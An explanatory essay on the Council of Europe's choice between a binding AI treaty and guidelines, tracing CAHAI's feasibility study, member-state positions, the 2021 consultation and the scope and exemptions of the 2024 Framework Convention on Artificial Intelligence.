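# Should the Council of Europe have pursued a binding AI treaty rather than guidelines?

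## The choice between a treaty and guidelines

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental human rights organisation. Between 2019 and 2021, its member states debated how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. They could write a treaty, which legally binds the states that join it, or issue recommendations and guidelines, which governments are free to ignore. They chose the treaty, and the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the convention") opened for signature in September 2024. On 23 October 2026, the treaty register listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, the European Union's. The convention was not yet in force because it needs five ratifications.

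People disagree about the choice because each instrument has advantages the other lacks. A treaty creates obligations that one state can hold another to, but it can take years to negotiate and no state has to join. Governments can agree a recommendation fairly quickly, act on it at once and revise it as the technology changes, but nobody can force them to follow it. However, negotiators can word a treaty so loosely that it commits a state to little more than a recommendation would.

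### Who was deciding

The Council of Europe dates from 1949 and is not part of the European Union. It had 47 member states during the debate and has had 46 since it expelled Russia in 2022. Under its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), individuals can take a state to the European Court of Human Rights. The Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, makes the Council's decisions. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), whose members come from national parliaments, can recommend but not legislate. In October 2020 it recommended a binding instrument on AI.

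On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers set up the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). Ó Fathaigh, in *Ad Hoc Committee issues Recommendation on AI and human rights*, links the decision to a meeting of the member states' foreign ministers in Helsinki that May. According to the Council of Europe's (2020) overview of its AI work, CAHAI had until the end of 2021 to examine whether a "legal framework for the development, design and application of artificial intelligence" was feasible and what it might contain. The framework had to be based on the organisation's standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. CAHAI could propose a treaty, a recommendation or a mixture, and the Committee of Ministers would then decide.

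The room was a crowded one. A factsheet of April 2021, the Council of Europe's *Composition of the CAHAI* (2021), lists 129 states and organisations:

- the 47 member states
- six observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States)
- 24 bodies of the Council of Europe itself
- nine international organisations
- 26 internet companies and trade associations, among them Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft
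- 17 human rights, civil society and academic organisations, such as Access Now and Human Rights Watch, a category that also took in the International Chamber of Commerce

Only the member states could vote, with one vote each. The companies and campaigners could attend and argue, at their own expense.

CAHAI's main product was the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), which favoured a mix of binding and non-binding texts. The committee adopted it on 17 December 2020, according to the Council of Europe's *The feasibility study on AI legal framework adopted by the CAHAI* (2020). A successor committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), later negotiated the convention.

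### The forms on offer

One of the possible instruments covered in Chapter 8 of the study was a protocol to the ECHR, a supplementary treaty that would add new rights, or AI-specific versions of existing ones, to those the European Court of Human Rights already applies. The advantage is that such a right could be recognised without waiting for a suitable case to reach the court. A protocol suits a right that can be stated in a sentence or two, but CAHAI did not think it suitable for detailed requirements.

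States could also update an existing treaty with a narrower subject. CAHAI mentioned the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, but the more natural candidate was Convention 108, the data protection treaty of 1981. By November 2020 it had 55 parties, made up of all the member states and eight others. States had already modernised it through a 2018 protocol, and the newer version is called Convention 108+. It gives people a right to know the reasoning behind automated processing whose results affect them, and a right not to be subject to significant decisions made by a machine alone without considering their views. States could extend the remit of their existing data protection authorities to AI. But the treaty covers only personal data, and many AI systems affect people without processing any.

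That left a new treaty, which could be a convention or a framework convention. Both are multilateral treaties under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, and both bind the states that join. A convention regulates its subject concretely, usually by creating rights and obligations, while a framework convention sets out broad principles and areas for action and leaves each state to work out the rest at home. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities is one example. CAHAI counted the Oviedo Convention on biomedicine of 1997 as another, though its title does not include the word "framework". States later added protocols to it on particular subjects, including a ban on human cloning. They could do the same for AI, agreeing on principles first and adding details when they were ready, although each protocol would need its own round of ratifications.

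Finally, the Committee of Ministers could adopt a recommendation or a declaration. Such texts are known as soft law because they set out what governments ought to do without legally obliging them to do it. CAHAI also classed guides, manuals, national codes of conduct, quality labels and certification schemes as soft law. A recommendation could stand alone or explain what a treaty means in practice.

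### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty does not bind any state when the Committee of Ministers adopts it. The treaty then opens for signature, and a state signs to show that it intends to join. The state consents to be bound only when it ratifies the treaty (some states "accept" or "approve" it instead, with the same effect), and its parliament usually has to agree first. The obligations take effect only after enough others have ratified. The Council of Europe (2024) set the threshold in the convention at five ratifications, at least three of them by member states, followed by a delay of three months or a little more.

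A government can vote for a treaty in Strasbourg and then not sign it, or sign it and never ratify it, and no one can make it act sooner. The Council of Europe acknowledged the possible delay in its feasibility study, where CAHAI estimated that the process from negotiation to entry into force could take anywhere from a couple of months to several years.

Ratification has a further limit when the treaty is a framework convention. Such a treaty typically places only a general duty on states to take certain actions, reach certain objectives or recognise certain rights. It does not give those rights to people or companies directly. If the text reads "each party shall take measures to achieve X", a judge cannot easily base an individual's claim on it, because it leaves the choice of measures to the state. Any claim comes later, from the national law that the state passes to carry out its duty.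 A convention with precise rights can give people claims directly in some countries. In others, such as the United Kingdom, no treaty has effect in the courts until parliament legislates, however exact its wording.

### One duty in five forms

CAHAI proposed a duty to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human being. If a town's website doesn't identify its chatbot as one, a woman applying for housing benefit might mistake it for a clerk. What she can do about it depends on whether states have written the duty into a treaty or into guidelines.

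| Form | Who owes the duty | Who can enforce it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol to the ECHR | The state, which may also have to protect her against private firms | She can, in the national courts and then before the European Court of Human Rights | Once the protocol is in force and her state has ratified it |
| Updated Convention 108+ | The state and, through national law, whoever processes her data | The national data protection authority | Once all the parties, or a set number of them, have accepted the amendment |
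| New convention | The state, which must in turn require notice from whoever runs the chatbot | She can, where national courts apply treaties directly; other parties can, under international law | Once the convention is in force and her state has ratified it |
| Framework convention | The state, by means of its own choosing | Other parties; she can only after her state has legislated | As for a convention, plus the time the national law takes |
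| Recommendation | Nobody, in law | Nobody | On adoption, wherever a government chooses to act |

In theory, the protocol gives her the most, because she would have a right of her own and an international court to uphold it. Using it would be slow, since she would first have to exhaust her options in the national courts. A complaint to a data protection authority would be cheaper and probably quicker. But if the chatbot only answers general questions and handles no personal data, an updated Convention 108+ would not cover it.

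Article 15 of the framework convention that the Council of Europe adopted requires each party to "seek to ensure", "as appropriate for the context", that people interacting with AI systems are told that they are doing so. Each government therefore has to make an effort, but it has some say in where notice is appropriate, and it may not need a new law. In its explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts existing legislation, administrative measures and non-binding guidance as possible ways of carrying out the obligations. If a government settles for a circular to local councils, people dealing with those councils have only the protection that the circular gives them. If another party thinks that too little, the two states are to settle the matter by negotiation or other peaceful means.

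For her, the recommendation is the worst of the five, but it came sooner. Council of Europe guidelines recommended this notice in January 2019, while the treaty version was still waiting for its ratifications in October 2026.

### The soft law already in place

The Council of Europe already had guidelines on AI when CAHAI was considering a treaty. By the spring of 2020, several parts of the organisation had issued non-binding texts, without a uniform definition of AI. Governments' response to these texts is some evidence of how effective guidelines are.

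The most authoritative guidelines came from the Committee of Ministers. On 8 April 2020, seven months after it set up CAHAI, the Committee adopted Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, meaning software that does things like sort and classify data, make recommendations or take decisions. The Committee asked governments to check their laws, their policies and their own practice in buying, building and using such systems against the guidelines in the appendix. Under Article 15 of the organisation's statute, the Committee may ask governments what they have done about a recommendation, but it cannot make them follow it.

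The January 2019 guidelines on AI and data protection have a firmer legal basis because they build on a binding treaty, Convention 108. The committee that oversees the convention wrote them for lawmakers and for AI developers, manufacturers and providers. It recommended that people be told when they are interacting with AI, that officials remain free to disregard a machine's advice, and that public bodies include standards such as transparency in their purchasing rules. The guidelines are not binding in themselves, but the convention applies to any AI system that processes personal data within its scope. Where a guideline restates a duty under the convention, a national authority can enforce that duty. The guidelines are therefore a poor test of what soft law can do without a treaty.

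The judicial ethics charter of December 2018, the oldest of these texts, is a better test. It was written by the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice, or CEPEJ (2018), the Council of Europe body concerned with how well courts work. Its five principles are respect for fundamental rights, non-discrimination, quality and security, transparency, and user control. User control means that a judge should be able to go back to the rulings and data behind a system's result, and to depart from that result. CEPEJ addressed the charter to legal technology firms and legal professionals as well as to public authorities. A treaty cannot do this directly because it binds only those who join it.

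At first, the only follow-up to the charter was an offer of help to anyone who wanted it. An advisory board followed in June 2022, according to CEPEJ, and in December 2023 CEPEJ released a questionnaire, the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023). Court managers answer its 29 questions about their own systems, and some answers lead to the advice "you should reconsider deploying this AI system". Four countries volunteered to try it in 2024, six years after the charter. *Report on the first use of the self-assessment tool for AI systems* (Quiniou, 2025) describes the systems they submitted: speech-to-text software in Spain, a transcription system in Estonia, a French tool that removes names from published rulings, and an Italian one that assigns criminal cases. All four were limited-risk systems that were already in use or being introduced, although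 CEPEJ had designed the questionnaire for use before a court buys or builds anything. The participants found it useful, but nobody tried it on software that predicts the outcome of a case or advises a judge, where the charter would matter most.

In May 2019 Dunja Mijatović, who held the independent office of Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, published "Unboxing artificial intelligence: 10 steps to protect human rights". Its recommendations to national authorities included assessing the human rights impact of an AI system before acquiring, developing or using it, consulting the public, setting up independent oversight and giving people a way to seek redress. Her follow-up review, *Human rights by design* (2023), is the broadest evidence available on how states responded to any of these texts. It found that states had acted on some of the points, but inconsistently, and that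 most impact assessment schemes were voluntary exercises for companies. She singled out the Netherlands as an exception because in 2022 it became the first member state to require public institutions to assess human rights impacts before using algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them, and to publish the results. This matches what she had recommended, though she did not show that her recommendation was the cause.

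This poor record is partly a failure of the four years of guidance. But Mijatović also suggested that progress on rules for private companies may have been slow because states were waiting for the outcome of the negotiations on AI law in the Council of Europe and the European Union. If she was right, some governments neglected the guidelines because a treaty was coming, and their record up to 2023 is weaker evidence against soft law than it first appears.

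## The arguments for and against a treaty, and who made them

CAHAI argued for a treaty on the grounds that existing law leaves gaps, voluntary rules work only when people choose to follow them, and common binding rules give states and companies legal certainty. Delegates disputed all three claims, and CAHAI included several of the objections in its feasibility study.

### Gaps in existing law

CAHAI accepted that human rights treaties, discrimination law and data protection law already applied to AI. But it argued in the Council of Europe's feasibility study that most of these laws predated the wide use of AI, and that some were too general. The right to a fair trial, for example, does not spell out whether a defendant can inspect and challenge evidence from an AI system, so judges might disagree about whether it does.

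Other laws were specific but easy to get around. Convention 108+ gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision made by a machine alone, but this may offer little protection if an official glances at the machine's answer and approves it. Discrimination law often protects listed characteristics such as sex and ethnicity, but an AI system can sort people into groups that match none of them and consistently charge one group more. Courts could hear individuals' complaints but were less able to remedy harm to an election or to the legal system as a whole.

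CAHAI doubted that states could fill these gaps by amending existing treaties. States had only just modernised Convention 108, the European Court of Human Rights was overburdened, and the Budapest Convention deals with cybercrime. At the December 2020 plenary, the Irish delegate pointed out that AI can cause problems without anyone committing a crime.

Some delegations doubted that CAHAI had proved the gaps in existing law. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2021) on that plenary, the Netherlands, Sweden and Israel wanted a more thorough analysis, and Canada wanted to know how far current law already addressed the risks. The Dutch delegate said CAHAI should show each new right to be necessary, useful and proportionate, and considered existing liability law sufficient until someone demonstrated a gap in it.

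A gap in the law also does not by itself justify a treaty, because national parliaments can legislate to fill it, and so can the EU, which proposed its own AI regulation in April 2021. The best reply is that a Council of Europe treaty could cover countries outside the EU. Christian Kastrop, a German state secretary, reminded the plenary that the Council's 47 members extended far beyond the EU. Twenty of those members were outside the EU.

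### Rules that depend on goodwill

CAHAI's main complaint about ethics guidelines was that their implementation "entirely relies on the goodwill of those involved". It had some evidence that this goodwill was lacking. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies by the autumn of 2020, but only seven national strategies stressed ethical requirements and international human rights standards. Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, researchers at ETH Zurich, surveyed AI guidelines for CAHAI and found that just over half mentioned human rights. CAHAI also saw a risk that companies would use self-regulation to avoid real regulation, especially where their interests differed from those of the people they might harm.

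This is a good argument against leaving companies to regulate themselves, but a weaker one against the soft law that the Council of Europe would have issued. A company's ethics code and a Committee of Ministers recommendation are both non-binding, and CAHAI often discussed them together, but a recommendation goes to governments, which can follow it by passing laws that bind every company in the country. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2020), some members of CAHAI's drafting group similarly argued in October 2020 that soft law guides national lawmakers and supports the development of binding domestic law.

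CAHAI also argued that self-regulation cannot replace states' existing duties under the ECHR to protect people. That too is a reason for national legislation, with or without a new treaty. The argument against soft law is its poor record, since governments could have legislated in response to the earlier Council of Europe texts and few did.

CAHAI thought that soft law was fast and flexible, and that it might appeal to more governments than a treaty. The Dutch delegate emphasized these advantages, telling the December plenary that an instrument's effectiveness was a separate question from its legal status. The delegate proposed working from the bottom up, so that states could learn which rules they needed and whether to write them for one sector or for all. The German delegate disagreed, arguing that effectiveness and legal certainty went together and that AI needed its own new legal instrument.

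The Dutch approach makes sense while nobody knows which rules work. But it relies on governments running the experiments and reporting what they learn, and a recommendation cannot make them do either.

### Legal certainty and its price

CAHAI thought that a concrete set of binding rules would make clear what governments and companies had to do, protect individuals and establish who was responsible when something went wrong. It also thought that people would have more reason to trust AI products from abroad if every country had the same rules. CAHAI argued that clear rules would help innovation too, since developers who do not know which rules apply may hold back useful work.

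One objection to a binding treaty was that it was too early for one. CAHAI conceded that states might refuse to join a treaty full of detailed obligations. If they did join, rigid rules could hold back research, some of which might save lives. Japan, an observer, went furthest in opposing a treaty. According to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2020) on the July plenary, its delegate said that states should avoid binding rules altogether, because a hostile market could leave them behind the rest of the world. The United States also warned against stifling innovation. Catelijne Muller, president of the AI policy group ALLAI and one of CAHAI's experts, replied that regulation should stifle irresponsible innovation.

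In December, Japan's delegate asked how states could regulate something they had trouble defining. CAHAI had a decent answer, which was that the Oviedo Convention does not define its subject either.

Ratification was a harder problem because it is voluntary. A treaty that only some states join might leave international rules more fragmented, particularly if important non-members such as the United States stay out. However, nobody can force a government to follow a recommendation either, so a state that never ratifies is in roughly the same position as it would be with a recommendation. The main loss from a failed treaty is the time spent on it, plus any guidelines that governments neglected while they waited.

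A treaty can cover more countries than guidelines can. Jörg Polakiewicz, the Council of Europe's director of legal advice, told the July plenary that recommendations are addressed only to member states, whereas non-members can join conventions. The Budapest Convention had 64 parties when the organisation had 47 members.

CAHAI's case for a treaty is weakest in its answer to the fear of rigid rules. It suggested making the treaty less detailed, or choosing a framework convention. That should make the treaty easier to sign, but it gives up much of the certainty that was supposed to justify a treaty. If ten countries can each carry out the treaty differently, a company that sells the same software in all of them learns little from it about the rules it must follow.

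### The combined answer

CAHAI proposed using both kinds of instrument. A binding "horizontal" treaty would set common principles and some more concrete provisions for every sector, while separate texts would cover particular sectors in detail. Those texts could be binding or non-binding, and states could revise them with less formality than the treaty. Alessandro Mantelero, an associate professor at the Politecnico di Torino, had recommended a similar approach to the July plenary, but with only non-binding sectoral texts.

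A treaty could give people a right to challenge decisions made with AI, while a recommendation told courts which records to keep so that a challenge was possible. If the technology changed, ministers could rewrite the recommendation without amending the treaty. This would address much of the worry that treaties are too slow to change. But the record-keeping rule may matter most to someone bringing a challenge, and courts would not have to follow it.

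### Which governments wanted what

CAHAI's drafting group split over the treaty at its meeting of 15–16 October 2020. Some members wanted the study to list every option without favouring any, and to leave a legally binding response out of the introduction. Others said that a list would give CAHAI no guidance. The group eventually agreed on a "binding mother convention or framework convention" with soft law instruments beneath it. The secretariat's report of the meeting does not name the states on either side.

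The Parliamentary Assembly backed a treaty a week later, on 22 October. In Resolution 2341 and Recommendation 2181, on the need for democratic governance of AI, it asked the Committee of Ministers to support a legally binding instrument, "possibly in the form of a convention". The Assembly wanted the instrument to cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, address all stakeholders and include ways to ensure that states carried it out. It had recently adopted companion reports on policing and criminal justice, discrimination, health care, labour markets, autonomous vehicles and neurotechnology. The Assembly's president, Rik Daems, however, asked the December plenary for an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements.

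The human rights bodies agreed that AI needed regulation, but some were clearer than others about the form it should take. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights told the plenary that its own research confirmed the gaps. It wanted safeguards in law and thought that guidelines could help too. The UN human rights office supported the study and called for an approach to regulation based on human rights. The minutes do not record either body asking for a treaty. CAHAI cited the ten steps of Mijatović, the Commissioner for Human Rights, when it proposed oversight bodies with powers to intervene. The campaign group Access Now argued more directly that enough effort had gone into soft law and that the Council of Europe could now produce the first far-reaching binding instrument.

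The minutes of the December plenary record that Belgium, Germany, Hungary, Poland and Russia supported a binding instrument, possibly with non-binding ones alongside it. The Netherlands, Sweden and two non-voting observers, Canada and Israel, wanted the study to present the options as alternatives without favouring any. Russia's delegate favoured a convention but also asked for a neutral conclusion. Japan had softened its July position and now urged careful consideration before any further step towards a binding text.

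None of the member states named in these minutes asked for guidelines instead of a treaty. The Dutch came closest, since they wanted CAHAI to consider soft law as an alternative to binding rules where it suited the context. For most of the 47 members, the minutes record no clear preference.

CAHAI adopted the study unanimously, but only after Sweden asked for more open wording in the conclusion. According to the minutes, members agreed that the legal framework "could include a binding legal instrument", with non-binding instruments as appropriate. Chapter 8 of the study kept the stronger wording that a suitable framework "would likely need to" combine binding and non-binding instruments. The record was still unsettled in February 2021, when a delegation not identified in the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2021) asked for the minutes to match the study's wording.

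### What industry said

Casper Klynge, Microsoft's vice president for European government affairs, told the December 2020 plenary meeting that observers like his company had a crucial part to play in working towards an international convention. The governments that wanted a binding instrument cited industry's support for one. The 2020 plenary minutes do not show technology companies leading the case for soft law.

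The European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, was the only named business group to warn against over-regulation and over-standardisation, which it urged CAHAI in July to avoid. Its concern was how much regulation there would be, so a short treaty could satisfy it. Internet companies also told the July meeting what form of instrument they expected, but the secretariat did not attribute any of these views to a named company. The recorded case for soft law therefore came from governments, mainly those of Japan and the Netherlands.

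### The 2021 consultation

CAHAI next put a questionnaire to institutions outside the committee. It ran from 30 March to 9 May 2021 and drew 260 replies, of which 234 came from Europe. In the Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021), the secretariat put 31% of respondents in civil society, 28% in government, 20% in academia and 19% in business. Three of the questions asked what should happen to AI systems that threaten human rights, democracy or the rule of law:

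| Threat from the system | Ban | Moratorium | Binding law | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and probable | 29% | 11% | 52% | 5% |
| Minor but probable | 4% | 5% | 58% | 28% |
| Serious but improbable | 7% | 13% | 61% | 13% |

Among respondents, 85% disagreed that self-regulation by companies was sufficient, and 74% disagreed that existing instruments, binding and non-binding together, were enough.

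These figures are strong evidence that the respondents wanted law, but much weaker evidence that they wanted a treaty, because no question asked them to choose between a treaty and a recommendation. "Binding law" could mean a national statute, so someone who wanted the Council of Europe to issue a recommendation and parliaments to legislate on it would have ticked that option too. The soft option in the table, ethics guidelines and voluntary certification, mixed company self-regulation with soft law for governments, a flaw that also weakens the feasibility study.

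Question 18 asked which sectors needed a binding legal instrument, with no option for "none", so anyone who held that view had to choose "other" or "no opinion". Question 47 came closer to the issue by asking whether audits, certification and other checks belonged in a binding or a non-binding instrument, but it did not ask which kind of instrument to adopt. Global Partners Digital's *GPD responds to Council Of Europe consultation on a legal framework* (2021) criticises the key questions for letting respondents only rank options or agree and disagree, with no room to explain.

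In its reply to the Council of Europe's consultation, printed in the *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (F to M)* (2021), the Saratov State Law Academy in Russia chose self-regulation even for serious and probable threats. It was one of only two respondents who fully agreed that self-regulation was sufficient. But in answer to question 18, on where a binding instrument was needed, it also ticked justice, law enforcement and public administration.

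The respondents also selected themselves. The secretariat's launch message, preserved in the *CAHAI* thread of the Internet Rights and Principles Coalition's mailing list, invited recipients to share the questionnaire. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2021) circulated a guide to answering it and asked other groups to pass the guide on. This was not improper, but with only 260 replies, a modest campaign could change the percentages.

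The secretariat also did not weight the replies, so the Municipality of Thebes counted as much as the French government. The F to M volume alone has nine replies from Maltese public bodies and about a dozen from Greek ones. The percentages describe the institutions that replied and are a poor guide to opinion across Europe.

Businesses that replied included Microsoft, Huawei and, in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of responses to the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation (A to E)* (2021), the technology company Atos and the European carmakers' association. The draft analysis gives only overall totals for the questions on regulation, so it does not show how businesses answered as a group. About 50 respondents were businesses, but only 14 respondents of any kind chose self-regulation for serious and probable threats, so at least about 36 businesses, or nearly three-quarters, did not. For minor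 but probable threats, 74 respondents preferred self-regulation, and they could have included every business.

### The recommendation of December 2021

The consultation probably had little to do with the choice of a treaty. Foreign ministers met in Hamburg on 21 May 2021, twelve days after the consultation closed and almost four weeks before the secretariat finished its draft analysis. According to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) on a June meeting of CAHAI's consultation group, the ministers reaffirmed in Hamburg that they were working towards a binding instrument with broad principles for all sectors, though "keeping an open mind". The consultation group noted the support for binding regulation in the replies, but its co-chair reminded members that the results did not bind CAHAI or the Council of Europe.

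In its final recommendation, a December 2021 paper on the possible elements of a legal framework, CAHAI proposed a legally binding instrument that would apply across sectors. Further instruments, binding or non-binding, would cover particular sectors where states needed them.

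## What the 2024 convention covers and what it leaves out

CAHAI wanted a treaty that covered both companies and public bodies. Under the convention that the Committee of Ministers adopted on 17 May 2024, governments must apply the rules to their own use of AI but can choose how to deal with most private firms. They can also exempt AI that serves national security, and the convention does not cover national defence.

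### Article 3, clause by clause

Article 3 limits the convention to activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Within that limit, the convention covers every stage of an AI system's life, from planning and data collection to retirement.

Paragraph 1(a) requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. The Council of Europe's explanatory report defines a public authority as any public-law body, from a town council to a supranational organisation, or any private person using official powers. If a ministry pays a company to run its benefits software, paragraph 1(a) applies to the company's work for the ministry.

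Paragraph 1(b) sets a looser duty for all other private actors. A party must "address risks and impacts" from these actors' AI in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. When it signs or ratifies, it must declare whether it will do this by applying the principles and obligations in Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the convention's substance, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, a government has to do more than acknowledge the risks, but it may not need a new law, and voluntary measures can count. The drafters expected governments that chose the second option to develop their approach over time, but Article 3 sets no deadline.

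Under paragraph 2, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, whoever carries them out. A government could still choose to apply it to its intelligence agencies. Exempt activities are still supposed to comply with international law, including human rights law, and to respect democratic institutions. The convention covers ordinary policing, unless national security is at stake, and the civilian uses of systems that also have security uses.

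Article 3(3) of the convention exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A laboratory that trains a hiring tool on its own computers would normally be exempt, but one that tests it on real applicants probably would not. The exemption ends once the developer makes the system available, and the convention then applies in principle to its design and development too.

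Paragraph 4 unconditionally excludes national defence. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's statute, which puts defence outside the organisation's remit. Other international law still applies to military AI.

### Three declarations on private firms

As of 23 October 2026, the register for the Council of Europe treaty listed only three declarations under paragraph 1(b) of Article 3. Norway declared on signing that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine, which signed in May 2025, chose "other appropriate measures" but named none, although Article 3 calls for each party to specify how it intends to meet its obligation. Ukraine's declaration does little more than repeat the treaty's wording, so a Ukrainian company could not learn from it what it would have to do.

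When it ratified in May 2026, the EU declared that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It will do this by implementing the AI Act, its 2024 AI regulation, and possibly other EU law. The EU has accepted the same chapters as Norway, but has also named the law it will use to apply them.

The other 18 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, can wait until they ratify before they choose.

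### One face recognition system, three users

Suppose a company sells the same face recognition system to a police force, a supermarket and an intelligence service in both Norway and Ukraine. Assume also that both states have ratified the convention and that it is in force.

The two declarations make no difference to the police, because paragraph 1(a) applies to them. Each state must have measures to assess and reduce the system's risks, protect privacy and prevent discrimination. It must ensure that the police document relevant information about the system and give it to the bodies authorised to see it. Where appropriate, the people affected should also get this information, in enough detail to contest a decision that rests largely on a match. Anyone the police stop because of a false match must have an effective way to complain. Each state must also assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium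 on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, but it can conclude that police face recognition is compatible with them.

The supermarket scans its customers' faces to spot known shoplifters. Norway must apply the same chapters to this use, although it can adjust the measures to the severity and probability of the harm. If the scanning violated a customer's rights, Norway would have to ensure that she had a way to complain and enough information to do so. Ukraine must also address the risks, but it could try to do this by persuading retailers to adopt a voluntary code. If the code had no complaints procedure, the customer would have to rely on other law, such as data protection law.

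Neither state has to apply the convention when the intelligence service uses the system to protect national security. The ECHR still binds both states, so any interference with privacy must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The exemption would probably not apply if the service used the same cameras only to record when its cleaners start and finish work.

The exemption could also cover the police. If officers use their cameras to look for a suspected terrorist, the government may argue that national security is at stake and that it need not apply the convention.

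### How the scope narrowed

CAHAI's final proposal, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2021), covered public and private actors and left national security for the negotiators to settle. The Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, who chaired CAHAI's successor, CAI, wrote the new committee's first text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), and then the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023). Both drafts covered private actors, as CAHAI's proposal had, and excluded only national defence.

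The Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from July, still made no distinction between public and private actors, but it added an exemption for research. The disagreement became visible only in December, when the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2023) set out the results of the second reading, with rival versions of Article 3 side by side.

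| Text | Private firms | National security | National defence | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAHAI's proposal, December 2021 | In | Undecided | Out | No exemption |
| Chair's drafts, June 2022 and January 2023 | In | In, but states could restrict some rights | Out | No exemption |
| Working draft, July 2023 | In | In, but states could restrict the principles where existing law allowed it | Same as national security | Out, unless testing could interfere with rights |
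| Second reading, December 2023 | Three options | Four options | Out, as a proposal | Several options |
| Final text, May 2024 | Each state chooses how to address the risks | Each state may exempt it | Out | Out until release, unless testing could interfere with rights |

One of the Council of Europe's December options applied the convention to everybody. Another applied it to public authorities, while parties would take "appropriate steps" over private entities. A third covered everybody but let parties deal with private-sector risks "progressively". The final text is closest to the second option, with the declaration added.

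The security exemption widened between the December draft and the final text. Two of the December options exempted only activities protecting "essential" security interests, and only "if" those activities complied with international law. The final text drops "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that", which a government can more easily read as an assumption than as a condition.

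However, the early drafts are weaker evidence of a retreat than the table suggests. They were the chair's proposals, and an asterisk marked the July 2023 scope clause as not yet discussed by the committee, so states may never have agreed to a broad scope.

The police in the example also gained from the removal of a proposed ban on biometric identification. CAHAI had named such identification, particularly where it leads to mass surveillance, as a use that might call for a ban. In its consultation, 53% of respondents wanted to prohibit face recognition in public spaces and 25% did not, according to ECNL's *AI policy, message delivered* (2021). The June 2022 draft would have required states to ban a list of practices, including public authorities' use of biometrics to identify people. The list was gone by January 2023. The July 2023 draft still required states to create mechanisms for imposing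 a ban or moratorium, but the final text only requires them to assess the need for one.

### The closed drafting group

Outsiders cannot follow how states got from the December options to the final wording, because the drafting group admitted only potential parties. The committee decided on this restriction in September 2022, according to the Council of Europe's report on CAI's January 2023 plenary. Six observer organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, asked it to reconsider and let them join the group or at least watch it work. Four member states supported closer observation, but the committee upheld its decision.

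Schneider argued that the process remained inclusive because CAI would hold a plenary before and after every drafting meeting, where observers would receive the new text with reasons for the changes and could propose their own wording. The rule excluded companies as well as campaigners from the drafting meetings. In all, 68 civil society and industry representatives took part in CAI as observers.

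The official report does not name the government that wanted a closed group. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a business observer's account, attributes the proposal to the United States, with support from Canada and the United Kingdom. According to this account, the committee never formally approved the proposal in September, although the minutes recorded it as approved. The account also reports that in January, Slovenia and Austria were among those sympathetic to the observers, but the UK and the EU asked the committee to uphold the decision and the other states agreed.

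*Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, relays a report by the news outlet Euractiv that the United States wanted to stop countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also alleged that the secretariat gave in to American pressure because it wanted a US signature. ICC supports the claim about who made the proposal, but the claims about motives rest only on the anonymous sources.

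The chair's arrangement worked badly for Article 3, because observers could comment on almost everything except the final version. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir (2024), in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy*, reviewed the text for PACE after attending several of the plenaries. She wrote that the drafting group settled some of the final compromises, particularly on scope, at the last moment and left the plenary "no time for meaningful analysis and debate".

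### What the governments wanted

Of the four non-EU states, Japan has the clearest position on record. In the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), it called the scope "unclear and too broad". It asked how "national defence" differed from "national security", and doubted that anyone could separate military from civilian systems at the design stage, since much AI can be both. It also thought several duties were too ambitious to carry out, including the bans, the risk assessments and the right to human review.

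The compilation includes comments from the UK but none from the United States or Canada. Statewatch describes the British comments as initial views from officials, written between administrations, that stress innovation and sparing companies unnecessary burdens. Because the UK did not ask for the treaty to cover the private sector, Statewatch suggests that the UK shared the American position. This inference is weak because Article 4 of the zero draft already covered private actors, although Statewatch believed the draft covered only the public sector. A government that was happy with that coverage had no need to ask for it.

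The evidence of what the United States wanted on private firms is indirect. Ævarsdóttir quotes an open letter to the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, in which campaigners suggested that the United States was worried about a clash with domestic law and was asking other states to give up safeguards. The December draft does not attribute its options to any state, and the only evidence on Canada is ICC's report that Canada supported the closed group.

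The EU's aims are better documented. In November 2022, its member states authorised the European Commission to negotiate on matters within the EU's exclusive competence. The stated purpose, as quoted by Statewatch, was "to protect the integrity of Union law" and to keep international and EU rules consistent. The EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and a treaty with different rules could have affected it.

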